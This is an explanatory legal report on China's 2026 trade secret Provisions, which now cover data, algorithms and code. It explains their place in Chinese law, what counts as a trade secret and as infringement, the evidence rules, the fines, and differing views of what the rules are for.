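# China's 2026 trade secret rules and their protection of data and algorithms

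## What changed on 1 June 2026 and the law behind it

China's market regulators use the Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets (商业秘密保护规定) to act against the theft of confidential business information. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the Provisions as Order No. 126 on 24 February 2026, and they took effect on 1 June 2026. Their 31 articles replace 12 from 1995, which the investor-advice site China Briefing describes as a time of paper drawings and printed customer lists.

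Article 5 of SAMR's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the Chinese text of the Provisions, now lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the kinds of technical information that can be a trade secret. The old list, in the State Administration of Industry and Commerce's *Certain Provisions on the Prohibition against Acts of Infringement on Business Secrets* (1995), ranged from designs and product ingredients to client lists and tender documents, but did not mention data or algorithms. Cheng (2026) reported in the state newspaper China Daily, in *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*, that legal protection now covered both "for the first time". However, the Supreme People's Court had already named them in instructions to judges in 2020.

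The protection comes from the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which China's legislature passed in 1993 and last amended in 2025. SAMR wrote the Provisions to apply that law.

### What a trade secret is

Under Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, commercial information is a trade secret if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its holder has taken suitable measures to keep it confidential. This definition is the same in the 2019 and 2025 versions of the statute, which Wei (2025) prints side by side in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*. No office registers trade secrets or examines them in advance, so a company learns for certain whether it had one only when a regulator or judge decides, after somebody has taken it.

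Suppose a food delivery company's engineers have found a good way to predict how long each restaurant will need for an order. The company could apply for a patent, which would give it exclusive use of the invention for up to 20 years, even against a rival that developed the same method independently. But the patent office publishes the inventions it patents, the method has to be new and inventive, and a bare mathematical method does not qualify. Copyright requires no application, but it protects the program only as the engineers wrote it. A rival that understands the method can write its own program from scratch without infringing.

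Trade secret protection covers the method itself and the delivery records behind it. It needs no filing and has no expiry date, but the company can act only against people who obtained the secret improperly, broke a duty to keep it, or knew or should have known that someone else had done so. Under Article 15 of the Provisions, a rival generally does nothing wrong by developing the method independently, or by buying a product on the open market and taking it apart. Protection ends once the method is common knowledge in the trade, regardless of who was to blame for the leak.

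For a software company this trade-off often works well. A buyer can take a machine apart to see how it works, but the delivery company runs its program on its own servers and customers see only a predicted time. An AI developer that sells a model's answers and keeps the model to itself is in a similar position. Trade secret law also protects work that no patent would cover. Article 7 of the Provisions treats failed experimental data as valuable if it brings a commercial benefit such as shorter development time, and a list of approaches that did not work can save a competitor months. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China*, a blog post on the Provisions, traces the protection of failed experiments to 2017, when the legislature removed a requirement that a secret have practical utility.

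The drawback is that a trade secret's scope is vague, because its owner has to define it during the dispute, whereas a patent has written claims that mark its limits. In *北京知产法院发布《侵犯商业秘密民事案件诉讼举证参考》* (2021), an announcement of guidance on evidence, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court acknowledged that the scope of a trade secret is less clear than that of a patent or trademark. It added that infringement is harder to see and that owners struggle to prove their cases, partly because they keep poor records.

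### Where the Provisions stand in Chinese law

The Law on Legislation fixes the rank of each kind of legal text in China. Statutes, which the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, rank below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Individual ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations. The Provisions are a departmental rule. Many commentaries have called them "regulations", but China IPR objects that this puts them a rank too high. The Provisions do not automatically prevail over a province's legislation. If it is unclear which applies, the State Council gives its opinion, and if it favours the ministry's rule, it must ask the Standing Committee to decide.

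Judicial interpretations are separate from this hierarchy. The Supreme People's Court issues them, sometimes jointly with the national prosecution service, to tell courts how to apply particular articles of a statute. The main one for civil trade secret cases is the Court's *关于审理侵犯商业秘密民事案件适用法律若干问题的规定* (2020), in force since 12 September 2020.

SAMR's order therefore binds the regulators who handle complaints, but it cannot widen the statute. Without a basis in a statute or a State Council measure, a ministry may not add to people's duties, cut their rights or enlarge its own powers. Article 24 of the Provisions, for example, only repeats the fines in Article 26 of the statute. Wei's comparison shows that the maximum of RMB 5 million (about US$744,000) was already in the statute's 2019 text, so regulators had the higher limit for seven years before SAMR updated its own rules. CMS's law firm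 note *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the maximum as rising from RMB 200,000 to RMB 5 million, which is correct as a comparison of the new rules with the old ones. Regulators also already had the power to seize property and check bank accounts, which China Briefing presents as part of the change.

SAMR could add detail, such as a list of acts that count as "improper means" of obtaining a secret. How courts can use that detail depends on the kind of case. 汪 explains in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务* that, under the Supreme People's Court's rules on citation, a civil judgment may not cite a departmental rule directly, though the judge may use it in the reasoning after checking that it is valid. A judgment in an administrative case may cite it directly. So if the delivery company sues a rival for damages, it has to argue from the statute and the Court's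 interpretation, but if a rival challenges a regulator's fine, the judges can cite the Provisions against it.

### Three routes for a victim

If an engineer takes a copy of the code and the restaurant records when leaving the delivery company and gives both to a competitor, the company can complain to a market regulator, sue, go to the police, or do more than one of these.

| Route | Who decides | What it can yield | Main limits |
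|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Market regulator, generally at city level for technical secrets | Stop order, confiscation of illegal gains, fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million (RMB 1 million to 5 million in serious cases) | No damages; the fine goes to the state |
| Civil | People's court | Damages, including punitive damages; injunctions | Slower; needs strong technical evidence |
| Criminal | Police, prosecutors and a criminal court | Prison for up to 10 years, criminal fines | Usually needs a loss or illegal gain of at least RMB 300,000; the victim does not control the case |

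The administrative route is attractive because it is fast. Once a company provides preliminary evidence and specific leads, inspectors can enter the competitor's premises and copy its files. A stop order generally lasts until the information is no longer a trade secret. The company cannot get money this way, as China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) points out. The 1995 rules allowed regulators to mediate over compensation when the owner asked, but the 2026 rules have no such article.

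The company must go to court to get compensation. Article 22 of the statute bases damages on the owner's actual loss or the infringer's profit. Before the 2025 amendment, a court could use the infringer's profit only when the loss was hard to calculate. If the infringer acted deliberately and the case is serious, the court may set damages at one to five times the loss or profit. A competitor that made RMB 2 million from the stolen method could owe up to RMB 10 million, plus the company's reasonable costs in stopping the infringement. If neither loss nor profit can be established, the court may award up to RMB 5 million depending on the circumstances, but the multiplier does not apply to that sum.

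Criminal liability normally starts at RMB 300,000 (about US$45,000) of loss or illegal gain. This threshold comes from *最高人民法院 最高人民检察院关于办理侵犯知识产权刑事案件适用法律若干问题的解释* (2025), a judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate that took effect on 26 April 2025. The threshold falls to RMB 100,000 if a court or regulator has punished the offender for trade secret infringement within the previous two years. A case moves into a more serious tier if the loss or gain reaches ten times the applicable threshold, or if the theft drives the owner into bankruptcy. If an engineer steals code that nobody has used yet, the loss can be calculated as a reasonable licence fee, so prosecutors can reach the threshold without showing that the company lost any orders.

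According to China Briefing, victims commonly go to the regulator first to stop the use and secure evidence, then sue for damages. A regulator that suspects a crime must pass the case on. If the infringer cannot pay everything it owes, Article 34 of the statute puts civil liability, including the victim's damages, ahead of fines.

### From the 1993 statute to the 2026 text

The Standing Committee adopted the Anti-Unfair Competition Law on 2 September 1993. SAMR's predecessor, the State Administration of Industry and Commerce, issued its 12-article rules on 23 November 1995 and revised them slightly in 1998. The rules then stayed unchanged while the legislature rewrote the law in November 2017 and amended it in April 2019. The 2019 amendment extended the list of prohibited acts and made civil cases easier for owners to prove by shifting part of the burden of proof to the accused.

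By then the 1995 rules were out of date on several points. They still required "practical applicability", which the statute had dropped, and still capped fines at RMB 200,000. They also defined a rights holder as a "citizen, legal person or other organization", which could be read to exclude individual foreigners. The United States asked about this wording at the World Trade Organization in 2002, according to China IPR. SAMR's new definition removes the wording and covers owners and those they license or authorise.

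On 15 January 2020 China and the United States signed the Phase One trade agreement, with a section on trade secrets. In the agreement's text, USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, China undertook to:

- make every natural and legal person potentially liable, including people who are not in business themselves;
- treat electronic intrusion, and inducing someone to break a duty of confidence, as forms of misappropriation;
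- shift the burden to the accused in civil cases once the owner has produced preliminary evidence;
- let courts grant preliminary injunctions against the use or attempted use of a claimed secret;
- stop requiring proof of actual loss before a criminal investigation can begin;
- forbid officials and outside experts to disclose secrets that companies submit in official proceedings.

Much of this was already Chinese law. The 2019 amendment, nearly nine months older than the agreement, covered hacking and people outside business, and its article on the burden of proof matches the American text almost item for item. A Shanghai court had granted a preliminary injunction in a trade secret case, *Eli Lilly v. Huang Mengwei*, in 2013. China IPR's chart *Comparing IP Commitments and Implementation* (2026) labels the civil commitments "regifting". That label fits the criminal commitment less well. Under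 the agreement, China was first to count repair costs towards the loss, and later to drop the actual-loss requirement altogether. The 2025 criminal interpretation counts repair costs and accepts a notional licence fee, but keeps a monetary threshold for most cases.

SAMR published a first draft of the Provisions in 2020. According to CMS, it then suspended the work so that the new rules would match the upcoming amendment to the statute. China IPR finds no political motive for the delay and describes domestic law reform as the strongest influence on the Provisions, ahead of American pressure. SAMR published a second draft on 25 April 2025, with comments due by 25 May.

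The Standing Committee passed the amended statute on 27 June 2025, as Xinhua's *China's revised anti-unfair competition law to take effect Oct 15* (2025) reported. China IPR's post is out of date in describing the statute as last amended in 2019. This barely affects its argument about rank, since the 2025 amendment left the definition of a trade secret and the list of forbidden acts unchanged. The amendment did revise the rules on damages, double the minimum fine in serious cases from RMB 500,000 to RMB 1 million, and extend the statute to acts abroad that disrupt competition inside China and harm businesses or consumers there.

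SAMR finished the Provisions four months after the amended statute took effect. The final text differs from the draft translated in National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases RFC for Regulations* (2025) in some ways that matter for software. SAMR added "code" to the list of technical information and moved most technical cases from county to city regulators. It also dropped a draft article that would have let regulators compare algorithms, source code or database structure to judge whether two programs are substantially identical.

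## How the Provisions work, from definition to fine

The delivery company whose engineer left with its code and restaurant records can complain to a market regulator. The articles of the Provisions roughly follow the order of such a case: which office handles it, whether the information is a trade secret, whether somebody infringed it, how the parties prove their points, and what the regulator may order.

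### Choosing the right office

Under Article 3, city-level regulators generally handle cases about technical secrets. A county regulator may take one only if SAMR agrees and the office is capable of the work. Complaints about business information, such as a stolen client list, can go to the county. The English translation on China IP Law Update omits the word "technical", which makes the rule appear to send every trade secret case to the city. The word is in SAMR's Chinese text and in the Japanese translation from the trade agency JETRO. The English version also omits the words that limit Article 29, on infringement abroad, to acts outside China.

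The company's code and prediction method are clearly technical information. The restaurant records could be technical or business information, since Article 5 lists data under both. Article 3 has no rule for a complaint that involves both kinds, so the city office, which can handle either, is the safer choice.

According to SAMR's explanatory note, its April 2025 draft would have let an owner complain either where the infringement happened or where the owner was located. The final text has no such rule, so the general rule in the Administrative Penalty Law applies, and the office at the place of the offence normally handles the case. A Shanghai company may therefore have to complain to the regulator in its competitor's home city.

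### Is it a trade secret?

Under Article 6, information is secret if, at the time of the alleged infringement, people who work in the field did not generally know it and could not easily obtain it. If the competitor publishes the delivery company's code a month after receiving it, the publication does not excuse the earlier act, but it can end protection from then on.

Information fails the test if it is common knowledge or standard practice in the trade, has appeared in a publication or at an open talk or exhibition, or is available to people in the field through other public channels. It also fails if it concerns only things like the size, materials or simple combination of parts in a product on sale, which anyone in the field can see by looking. But a company can create a trade secret from public information. For example, a cleaned-up dataset that matches restaurants' public menus and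 opening hours with measured preparation times may pass the test.

This test is probably a smaller change than the law firm DLA Piper suggests in *China Strengthens Trade Secret Protections* (2026), which presents it as a much lower hurdle than the 1995 test. The 1995 test protected only information that nobody could obtain directly through public channels. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to use the new test in civil cases since 2020, and SAMR explains in its note on the draft that it borrowed from the Court so that regulators and judges would apply the same concepts. Article 6 also still includes the item on "other public channels", without requiring that those channels be easy to use, so a regulator who reads that item literally could be about as strict as before.

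Commercial value is easier to show. Article 7 accepts actual or potential value, and its examples include higher revenue, more users, lower costs and a better reputation. Interim results and failed experiments can both qualify. The Court's version is slightly narrower. According to a summary by the legal website China Justice Observer, it requires the information to be valuable because the public does not know it, a link that Article 7 omits. The difference should seldom matter, since information that gives a company an edge usually does so because its rivals lack it.

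The remaining test concerns the owner's own conduct. Article 9 requires measures that are reasonable in view of the nature of the secret, the medium that holds it and its commercial value. Eight kinds count:

1. a confidentiality agreement, or a confidentiality clause in another contract;
2. internal rules, training or written notices that tell staff, former staff, suppliers, customers and visitors to keep the information secret;
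3. barring or restricting entry to sensitive workshops, laboratories and offices, or managing them as separate zones;
4. for remote work and cross-border collaboration, technical measures such as tiered access rights, data masking and activity logs;
5. marking, sorting, isolating, encrypting or sealing secrets, or limiting who can reach them;
6. limits on using, accessing, storing or copying through computers, network equipment and storage devices;
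7. making departing employees register, return, erase or destroy what they hold, with a continuing duty of confidence;
8. other reasonable measures.

Most of these confidentiality measures were already familiar to Chinese courts. The Supreme People's Court gave judges a list of seven in 2020, and the part that the patent law firm SLW sets out in English matches SAMR's list almost item for item. SAMR added the entry on remote work and cross-border collaboration.

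Article 9 defines what counts as a confidentiality measure but does not instruct companies to take one, although some news reports have said that they now must. The articles that do create duties use 应当 ("shall") or 不得 ("must not"). Article 4 only encourages companies to build protection systems, and the fines in Article 24 apply only to people who infringe a secret. If the delivery company leaves its code on an open server, it breaks no rule in the Provisions (though it may break data security law), but it has no trade secret to enforce when somebody copies the code.

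SAMR's 2025 draft used stronger language. It included a chapter on building a protection system, which, according to the explanatory note, made clear that companies have primary responsibility (主体责任) for guarding their own secrets. The final text has no such chapter.

None of the listed measures is legally mandatory, though DLA Piper tells employers only that "not every listed measure" is. A company needs enough of them to pass the test, and how many depends on what it is protecting. DLA Piper warns that courts may reject a claim that rests on a broadly worded confidentiality agreement alone. An agreement that every new employee signs on the first day may be adequate for a minor price list, but a company protecting a prediction method that took years to develop would be unwise to rely on it without also restricting access to the code.

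### Which acts count as infringement

Article 10 forbids obtaining a secret by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means. This wording comes from the statute, and SAMR added examples. One covers entering an owner's office systems, servers, mailboxes, cloud drives or accounts without permission, or using malicious programs or security flaws to obtain secrets. Another covers paying, threatening or deceiving an employee to get the secret. Copying a document is also improper if someone could work out the secret from it, even if the document doesn't state it.

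The example that best fits the engineer is downloading or sending secrets to an email account, cloud drive or device outside the owner's control. It applies to people who never had permission, who went beyond it, or whose permission had run out. The engineer may have been allowed to open the code at work, but moving it to a private cloud account without permission is already an infringement. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *China updates administrative trade secret protection* (2026), points out that regulators can therefore act before anyone has used or disclosed the secret. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, in *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), treats such transfers as a type of hacking, but Article 10 lists them separately from breaking into a system. The delivery company therefore does not need to show that the engineer got past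 any security.

Article 11 forbids disclosing or using a secret that somebody obtained improperly, or letting others use it. Telling one outsider counts as disclosure. "Use" includes working with a modified version of the secret and adjusting one's business based on it. So the competitor would still be using the code if it rewrote it in another programming language, and it would be using the restaurant records if it only consulted them to decide which restaurants to approach.

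Article 12 covers people who obtain a secret legitimately and then break a duty to keep it. The duty can come from a contract or an employer's internal rules. Even without either, it can arise from the nature of the dealings and the principle of good faith. An owner can also impose it on those who learned the secret while helping with development, production, inspection or certification, such as an outside laboratory that tests the delivery company's app.

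Under Article 13, the competitor is also responsible for encouraging the breach. A hint or the promise of a job can be enough, as can providing money, technology or equipment to someone the competitor knows, or should know, is infringing a trade secret.

Suppose instead that the competitor bought its prediction system from a small consultancy and denies knowing about the theft. Article 14 makes a third party liable if it knew or should have known that somebody else had obtained or passed on the secret unlawfully. Regulators consider how confidential the information was, whether the channel was reasonable, the price, the third party's relationship with the owner, and industry practice. Buying a complete system for a tenth of its development cost from a consultancy founded by the delivery company's former engineer would suggest that the competitor should have known. Article 14 also covers people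 who are not in business, so the engineer is personally liable.

Article 15 generally exempts independent development, reverse engineering, former employees' use of their general skills, and lawful reports of wrongdoing to the authorities.

### What the company has to bring

Article 17 requires preliminary evidence that the information is a trade secret, plus specific leads suggesting infringement. Under Article 18, the evidence generally covers how and when the information originated, why it is not public, what it is worth and how the owner protected it. A software company with dated records of each code change, signed agreements and access logs will already have most of this evidence.

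The standard for leads is lower. It is generally enough to point to signs that the suspect had a channel or opportunity to get the secret, broke through the owner's protection, obtained the secret, or has disclosed or used it or may do so. A log showing that the engineer downloaded the whole program on the last day of work would help meet this standard.

Article 19 requires the regulator to open a case on a complaint if it has jurisdiction, the time limit for penalties has not passed, and there is preliminary evidence of an infringement that deserves a penalty. A complainant needs only leads about the infringement, so a weak complaint can fail at this stage, before any inspector visits the competitor. The owner is responsible for the truth of what it submits, and Article 17 forbids inventing infringements, using complaints for extortion, or abusing the right to complain.

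Under Article 22, either side can commission a qualified appraisal institution, or a person with specialist knowledge, to assess whether the information was public and whether the two sides' information is substantially the same. Expert opinions are likely to matter a great deal in software cases because SAMR dropped the draft article on how to compare two programs.

### The inference in Article 20

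The delivery company will seldom have direct proof that its method is in the competitor's program, because that program runs on the competitor's servers. Article 20 allows the regulator to rely on circumstantial evidence. The regulator may find infringement if evidence shows that the competitor's information is substantially the same as the secret and that the competitor had the means to obtain it. This does not apply if evidence shows that the competitor obtained or used the information lawfully.

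Morgan Lewis calls this a "burden-shifting mechanism" under which the accused has to disprove a presumption of infringement. Hogan Lovells also describes a presumption and considers it aligned with the burden shift in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The three relevant texts are worth comparing:

| Text | Applies to | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 rules, Article 5 | Complaints to regulators | The owner proves that the accused uses the same information and could have obtained the secret | If the accused cannot or will not prove a lawful source, the regulator may find infringement |
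| Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Article 39 | Civil trials | The owner offers preliminary evidence of infringement, for example access plus substantially the same information | The accused must prove that it did not infringe |
| 2026 Provisions, Article 20 | Complaints to regulators | Evidence shows substantially the same information and access | The regulator may find infringement, unless evidence shows a lawful source |

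The statute shifts the burden of proof by stating that the accused "shall prove" (应当证明), and Wei's comparison shows that both the 2019 and 2025 versions limit this rule to civil trials. Article 20 uses only "may find" (可以认定), so a regulator who is unconvinced by the match can decline to draw the inference. It also does not specify who must produce evidence of a lawful source, and an inspector might find that evidence in the competitor's own files. SAMR seems to draw the same distinction. Its note on the draft places the statute's burden shift in civil trials and describes the draft's own evidence provisions as rules for assessing and accepting what the two sides submit.

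Article 20 is therefore better described as a permitted inference than as a shift in the legal burden of proof. The State Administration of Industry and Commerce gave its inspectors much the same power in 1995. The 1995 wording put more explicit pressure on the accused, who lost if they failed or refused to prove a lawful source. SAMR has widened the inference in one respect by replacing "uniform or identical" with "substantially the same", which should help an owner whose code a competitor has lightly altered.

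In practice, the competitor would still be unwise to stay silent. The regulator can fine it if its program closely matches the stolen one and the engineer now works in its office. Article 20 also requires the competitor to provide relevant material truthfully. Under Article 35 of the statute, obstruction carries a fine of up to RMB 100,000 for an organisation and RMB 10,000 for an individual, twice the limits before the 2025 amendment. But if the competitor challenges the penalty in court, the Administrative Litigation Law requires the regulator to prove that its decision was sound.

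The inference does not establish that the information was secret. Secrecy is easier for an owner to establish in court. Once the owner offers preliminary evidence that it took confidentiality measures and reasonably indicates an infringement, Article 39 of the statute requires the accused to prove that the information is not a trade secret. The Provisions contain no equivalent, so a complainant needs at least some evidence from the start that the information is not publicly known and has commercial value. As Hogan Lovells says, Article 20 makes administrative cases easier to prove than they would be without it, but owners have had most of that advantage since 1995.

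### Inspecting the competitor

During an investigation, Article 23 allows regulators to:

- enter and inspect the business premises;
- question the suspect and others, and require them to explain or hand over material;
- consult and copy contracts, accounts, records and correspondence;
- seal or seize property connected with the suspected infringement;
- check the business's bank accounts.

Each of these steps needs written approval from the head of the regulator. For seizures and bank checks, the approval must come from the city level or above, even if a county office is running the case. Inspectors should also avoid or minimize disruption to normal business. They will see some of the competitor's own confidential material, and Article 21 requires them to keep what they learn secret and to leave trade secrets out of any decision they publish.

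The list closely copies the one in the statute. Regulators could already make seizures and check bank accounts before the 2019 amendment, as the law firm Covington explained in *China Amends Trade Secret Law to Further Favor Rights* (2019), although Morgan Lewis presents these as newly express powers. The 2025 amendment gave regulators a new power that Article 23 does not mention. Under Article 18 of the statute, they may call in the managers responsible at a suspected company, ask for an explanation and require them to propose improvements.

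The old rules let regulators order an interim stop to sales of products made with an owner's secret, a power missing from the 2026 text. Under the 1995 version, the owner could request the order if it faced irreparable loss and guaranteed in writing to answer for the consequences. The same article let inspectors detain drawings and software, but the 1998 revision removed that power from the article and kept the sales order. Seizing a competitor's servers might have a similar effect, but a company that needs the competitor to stop before the case ends would generally do better to ask a court for an injunction.

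### Stopping the infringement

If the regulator finds infringement, it must order the competitor to stop. Under Article 25, this generally means erasing whatever the competitor obtained, returning or destroying the documents and devices that hold the secret, and no longer using the secret unless the owner agrees otherwise. It also generally means destroying products and half-finished goods that contain the secret, unless the owner agrees to another solution, such as buying them.

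Some of these powers date from 1995, when regulators could order an infringer to return drawings and software. They could also supervise the destruction of products, but only those that would reveal the secret once sold. The new article has no such limit. Its order to erase the secret also suits digital theft better than an order to return something, since the competitor could hand back the engineer's laptop and keep copies.

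The order generally lasts as long as the secret does, and a good prediction method may stay useful for years. The order could therefore be worth more to the delivery company than any fine on its competitor.

### The fines, and where the increase came from

Morgan Lewis and DLA Piper, like CMS, measure the increase in fines from the 1995 ceiling of RMB 200,000. The legislature had already made the increases in three steps:

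| Text | Ordinary case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 rules | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 | No separate range |
| Statute as revised in 2017 | RMB 100,000 to 500,000 | RMB 500,000 to 3 million |
| Statute as amended in 2019 | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | RMB 500,000 to 5 million |
| Statute as amended in 2025 | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | RMB 1 million to 5 million |
| 2026 Provisions | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | RMB 1 million to 5 million |

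Covington gives the 2017 figures, and China Justice Observer gives the same RMB 3 million ceiling. The 2017 revision took effect on 1 January 2018, so the RMB 200,000 limit had been obsolete for more than eight years when the Provisions replaced it. Confiscation of illegal gains was added in 2019.

Between 2019 and 2025, the fine ranges for serious and other cases overlapped, so a regulator could impose RMB 800,000 in either. Since the 2025 change to the minimum fine, a finding that a case is serious normally means a fine of at least RMB 1 million, so the definition of "serious" in Article 26 matters more. A case is serious if the owner's direct loss is relatively large, if the infringement badly harms the owner's business or endangers national or public interests, or if the infringer does it again within two years of an administrative penalty for the same thing. Regulators may also find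 other circumstances serious.

Article 26 gives no figure for a large loss. SAMR's 2025 draft had rules for calculating the owner's losses and the infringer's gains, but the final text omits them. The criminal threshold makes the large-loss ground harder to apply, because regulators must refer suspected crimes to the police, and these normally start at a loss of RMB 300,000. Regulators may therefore use the ground mostly for smaller losses, or for cases that the police and prosecutors decline to pursue.

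If the competitor made RMB 2 million from the stolen method, it would lose that sum and pay a fine, for a total of RMB 2.1 million to 3 million in an ordinary case and RMB 3 million to 7 million in a serious one. Confiscation has no upper limit, so it would exceed the fine if the theft were very profitable. The engineer faces a separate penalty. The statute sets the same fine ranges for individuals as for companies, and even the minimum of RMB 100,000 is heavy for most employees.

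Article 32 of the statute provides for a lighter or reduced penalty when, for example, the infringer voluntarily undoes the harm, and for no penalty when the violation was minor, caused no harm and ended promptly. In a notice of 25 March 2026, SAMR told local regulators to keep penalties reasonable, apply these rules accurately and leave room for innovation and free competition. In the same notice, it called for stronger protection of AI and other new industries, so someone who steals trade secrets from an AI developer may not get leniency.

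The penalty also goes on the infringer's public credit record. Both the competitor and the engineer can contest the penalty under Article 36 of the statute by applying for administrative reconsideration or suing the regulator.

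## Four readings of what the Provisions are for

Article 1 of SAMR's text gives the Provisions two purposes, strengthening trade secret protection and keeping market competition fair. The 2025 draft had a longer list, which also included research and innovation in China IP Law Update's translation. Neither version of the article mentions national security or technology leaving China.

SAMR and state media present the Provisions as protection for every company against digital theft. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property at Berkeley, sees an overdue update to an enforcement route that few companies use. The news agencies Bloomberg and AFP treat the Provisions as part of China's technology rivalry with the United States. Lawyers who advise multinationals see both a faster remedy and a new risk for their clients.

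### SAMR and state media: protecting companies in a digital economy

When SAMR published the April 2025 draft, it gave two reasons for replacing the old rules. One was that companies now hold important secrets in digital form, which makes both guarding them and investigating their theft technically demanding. The other was that developed economies had adopted new trade secret rules and multilateral trade agreements had set clear requirements. SAMR wanted China to meet what it called "international high-standard economic and trade rules".

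State media have mostly repeated the digital argument. In late May 2026 an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, praised the Provisions for adapting to the digital era. Bloomberg quoted it in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China adds data, AI to trade secret rules to block leaks*. The article said that data, algorithms, programs and code have become companies' core trade secrets, and that electronic intrusion and remote scraping now often threaten them. Three months later the legal newspaper 法治日报 printed almost the same sentence in *2024年以来查办侵犯商业秘密案件383件* (2026), while describing SAMR's work. The wording is therefore probably a standard official explanation and not People's Daily's own assessment.

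The economic argument behind it is that Chinese companies are investing heavily in AI and cloud computing, and that their advantage, as Cheng reported in China Daily, increasingly depends on algorithms and data instead of physical assets. The delivery company's prediction method and restaurant records, for example, may be worth more than anything in its offices, and an engineer can copy both in minutes.

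A commentary in the provincial newspaper Fujian Daily on 5 June applied the argument to private companies, which it credited with over 70% of Fujian's technological innovation. It argued that manufacturers had struggled to protect recipes and business records, and that algorithms, AI training data and failed experiments were even harder to protect. It considered SAMR's rules timely for the province.

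SAMR also argues that regulators needed better tools. In August 2026 Yao Lei, who heads the SAMR bureau responsible for unfair competition, described trade secret cases as hard to prove, hard to open and hard to decide (举证难、立案难、认定难), and said the Provisions strengthen the administrative means of dealing with all three problems. Articles 18 to 20, which cover leads, the duty to open a case and the permitted inference, correspond roughly to those problems.

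Yao described the Provisions as guidance for all kinds of companies, and cited cases in Shanghai and Jiangsu in which regulators had acted for foreign-invested companies. Article 2 supports the claim of equal coverage. It defines a business operator as any person or organisation that produces or trades goods or provides services, with no nationality condition.

Officials also present trade secrets as assets that the state can help companies manage. By the end of 2025, China had nearly 30,000 local service points for trade secret protection, according to 法治日报. Shandong province has issued 37 protection guides for 17 industries. Foshan has opened a window for loans secured on trade secrets and has lent up to RMB 30 million, so a company that can define its secrets well enough to defend them may also be able to borrow against them.

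### Cohen: overdue modernisation

A summary on Cohen's blog, China IPR, describes the Provisions as administrative modernisation and "not as a major legal reform". Cohen has worked on intellectual property in China for nearly 40 years and directs the Asia IP Project at the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, but the views on the blog are personal.

One of Cohen's reasons is that a departmental rule cannot widen the statute it applies. Another is that Chinese and foreign owners have rarely used the administrative route, so even a thorough rewrite of its rules starts from a low level of use.

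Cohen's March 2026 post on China IPR also gives a historical explanation for the timing of the rewrite. The officials who wrote the 1995 rules were mainly concerned with market order and disputes between domestic businesses, including cases where employees took secrets to a competitor, and did not plan for disputes over complex technology. China has since developed industries that depend on trade secrets in complex technology. A drug company, for example, may never patent its cell-culture techniques or its methods for moving from laboratory to factory production, and may spend heavily on experiments that fail before one succeeds.

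Cohen names three forces behind the change: domestic law reform, foreign engagement and pressure, and China's own technological and economic development. In the post, Cohen ranks law reform first but also describes the need to deal with theft by employees, digital theft and confidential information in modern industries as "perhaps the most significant factor". These statements are consistent if the legislature was responding to that need, although Cohen does not state this connection explicitly.

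The best example for Cohen's view is the legislature's removal of the practical-utility requirement in 2017. The subject had come up in a US–China dialogue on innovation, but Cohen found no sign that it reached the high-level trade talks. He also identifies no clear foreign source for the list of confidentiality measures or the exemption for reverse engineering, which he says supports the spread of technology within China.

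Cohen still credits foreign pressure with encouraging better enforcement, and says that pressure during the first Trump administration helps explain changes to the legislation. He hopes the new text will attract foreign owners to a route they have long overlooked, but warns that China publishes too little data to show whether earlier reforms improved enforcement.

### Bloomberg and AFP: keeping technology and talent in China

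Bloomberg described the Provisions as a step to prevent technology leaks during "intensifying strategic competition with the US". It based this reading largely on other Chinese government actions at the time. On 1 June, the day the Provisions took effect, the State Council released rules on outbound investment. These bar domestic investors from transferring restricted goods, technology or data abroad without prior approval, and companies from providing technical training that helps such exports. Bloomberg also pointed to the April order that Meta undo its purchase of the AI startup Manus, and to limits on foreign travel by leading AI staff.

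This reading rests on a pattern. By early June the government had acted on four ways technology can leave a country: the sale of a company, an investment, an expert who moves abroad and a stolen file. It is reasonable to ask whether the measures share a purpose, but the pattern is easy to overstate. The subheading in Free Malaysia Today lists the ban on technical training beside limits on file access, as if both came from the trade secret rules, but the ban is in the State Council's investment rules.

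The confidentiality measures for cross-border collaboration and Article 29 on infringement abroad also fit this reading, though Bloomberg noted that the rules do not specify how regulators would enforce Article 29. Neither agency mentioned Article 26, which would have helped their case because it treats an infringement as serious if it endangers national interests, even if the owner's loss is small.

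AFP put more weight on motive. Its report, in The Sun Daily's *China tightens trade secret rules amid tech rivalry* (2026), linked the Provisions to China's drive for technological self-reliance and said the government treats technological dominance as a matter of national security. AFP also reported that the White House had accused Chinese entities in April of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, but that officials from both countries had confirmed in May that they would keep discussing AI. Euronews' *New trade secret rules* (2026) similarly called the Provisions China's latest move to protect AI secrets.

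Both agencies highlighted a monthlong campaign that SAMR launched on 1 June, focused mainly on biomedicine, semiconductors and AI. Xinhua's announcement, which AFP quoted, called for a crackdown on "job-hopping with trade secrets" and "malicious poaching". Bloomberg called the effort an enforcement campaign, while SAMR calls it a "service month" to improve companies' ability to protect trade secrets. Euronews reported that SAMR has held one every June since 2023.

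Both descriptions have some basis. SAMR reported that the 2026 event included 1,514 training sessions with about 27,000 participating companies, and 法治日报 lists tougher action against infringers among the event's aims. But an annual event is weaker evidence of a new policy than a campaign created for the occasion would be.

### Lawyers for multinationals: a faster remedy and a new risk

Law firms wrote for companies that might use the Provisions or face an investigation under them. In a note of 17 March 2026, K. Lesli Ligorner and Xiaoqian Zhou of Morgan Lewis concluded that the new regime "should benefit employers". They expected theft to become easier for companies to prove, and pointed to higher fines and the detailed list of electronic acts that count as infringement. They advised employers to review their confidentiality agreements, adopt the technical safeguards that SAMR now recognises,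 and have departing employees return or delete secrets and confirm their continuing duties in writing.

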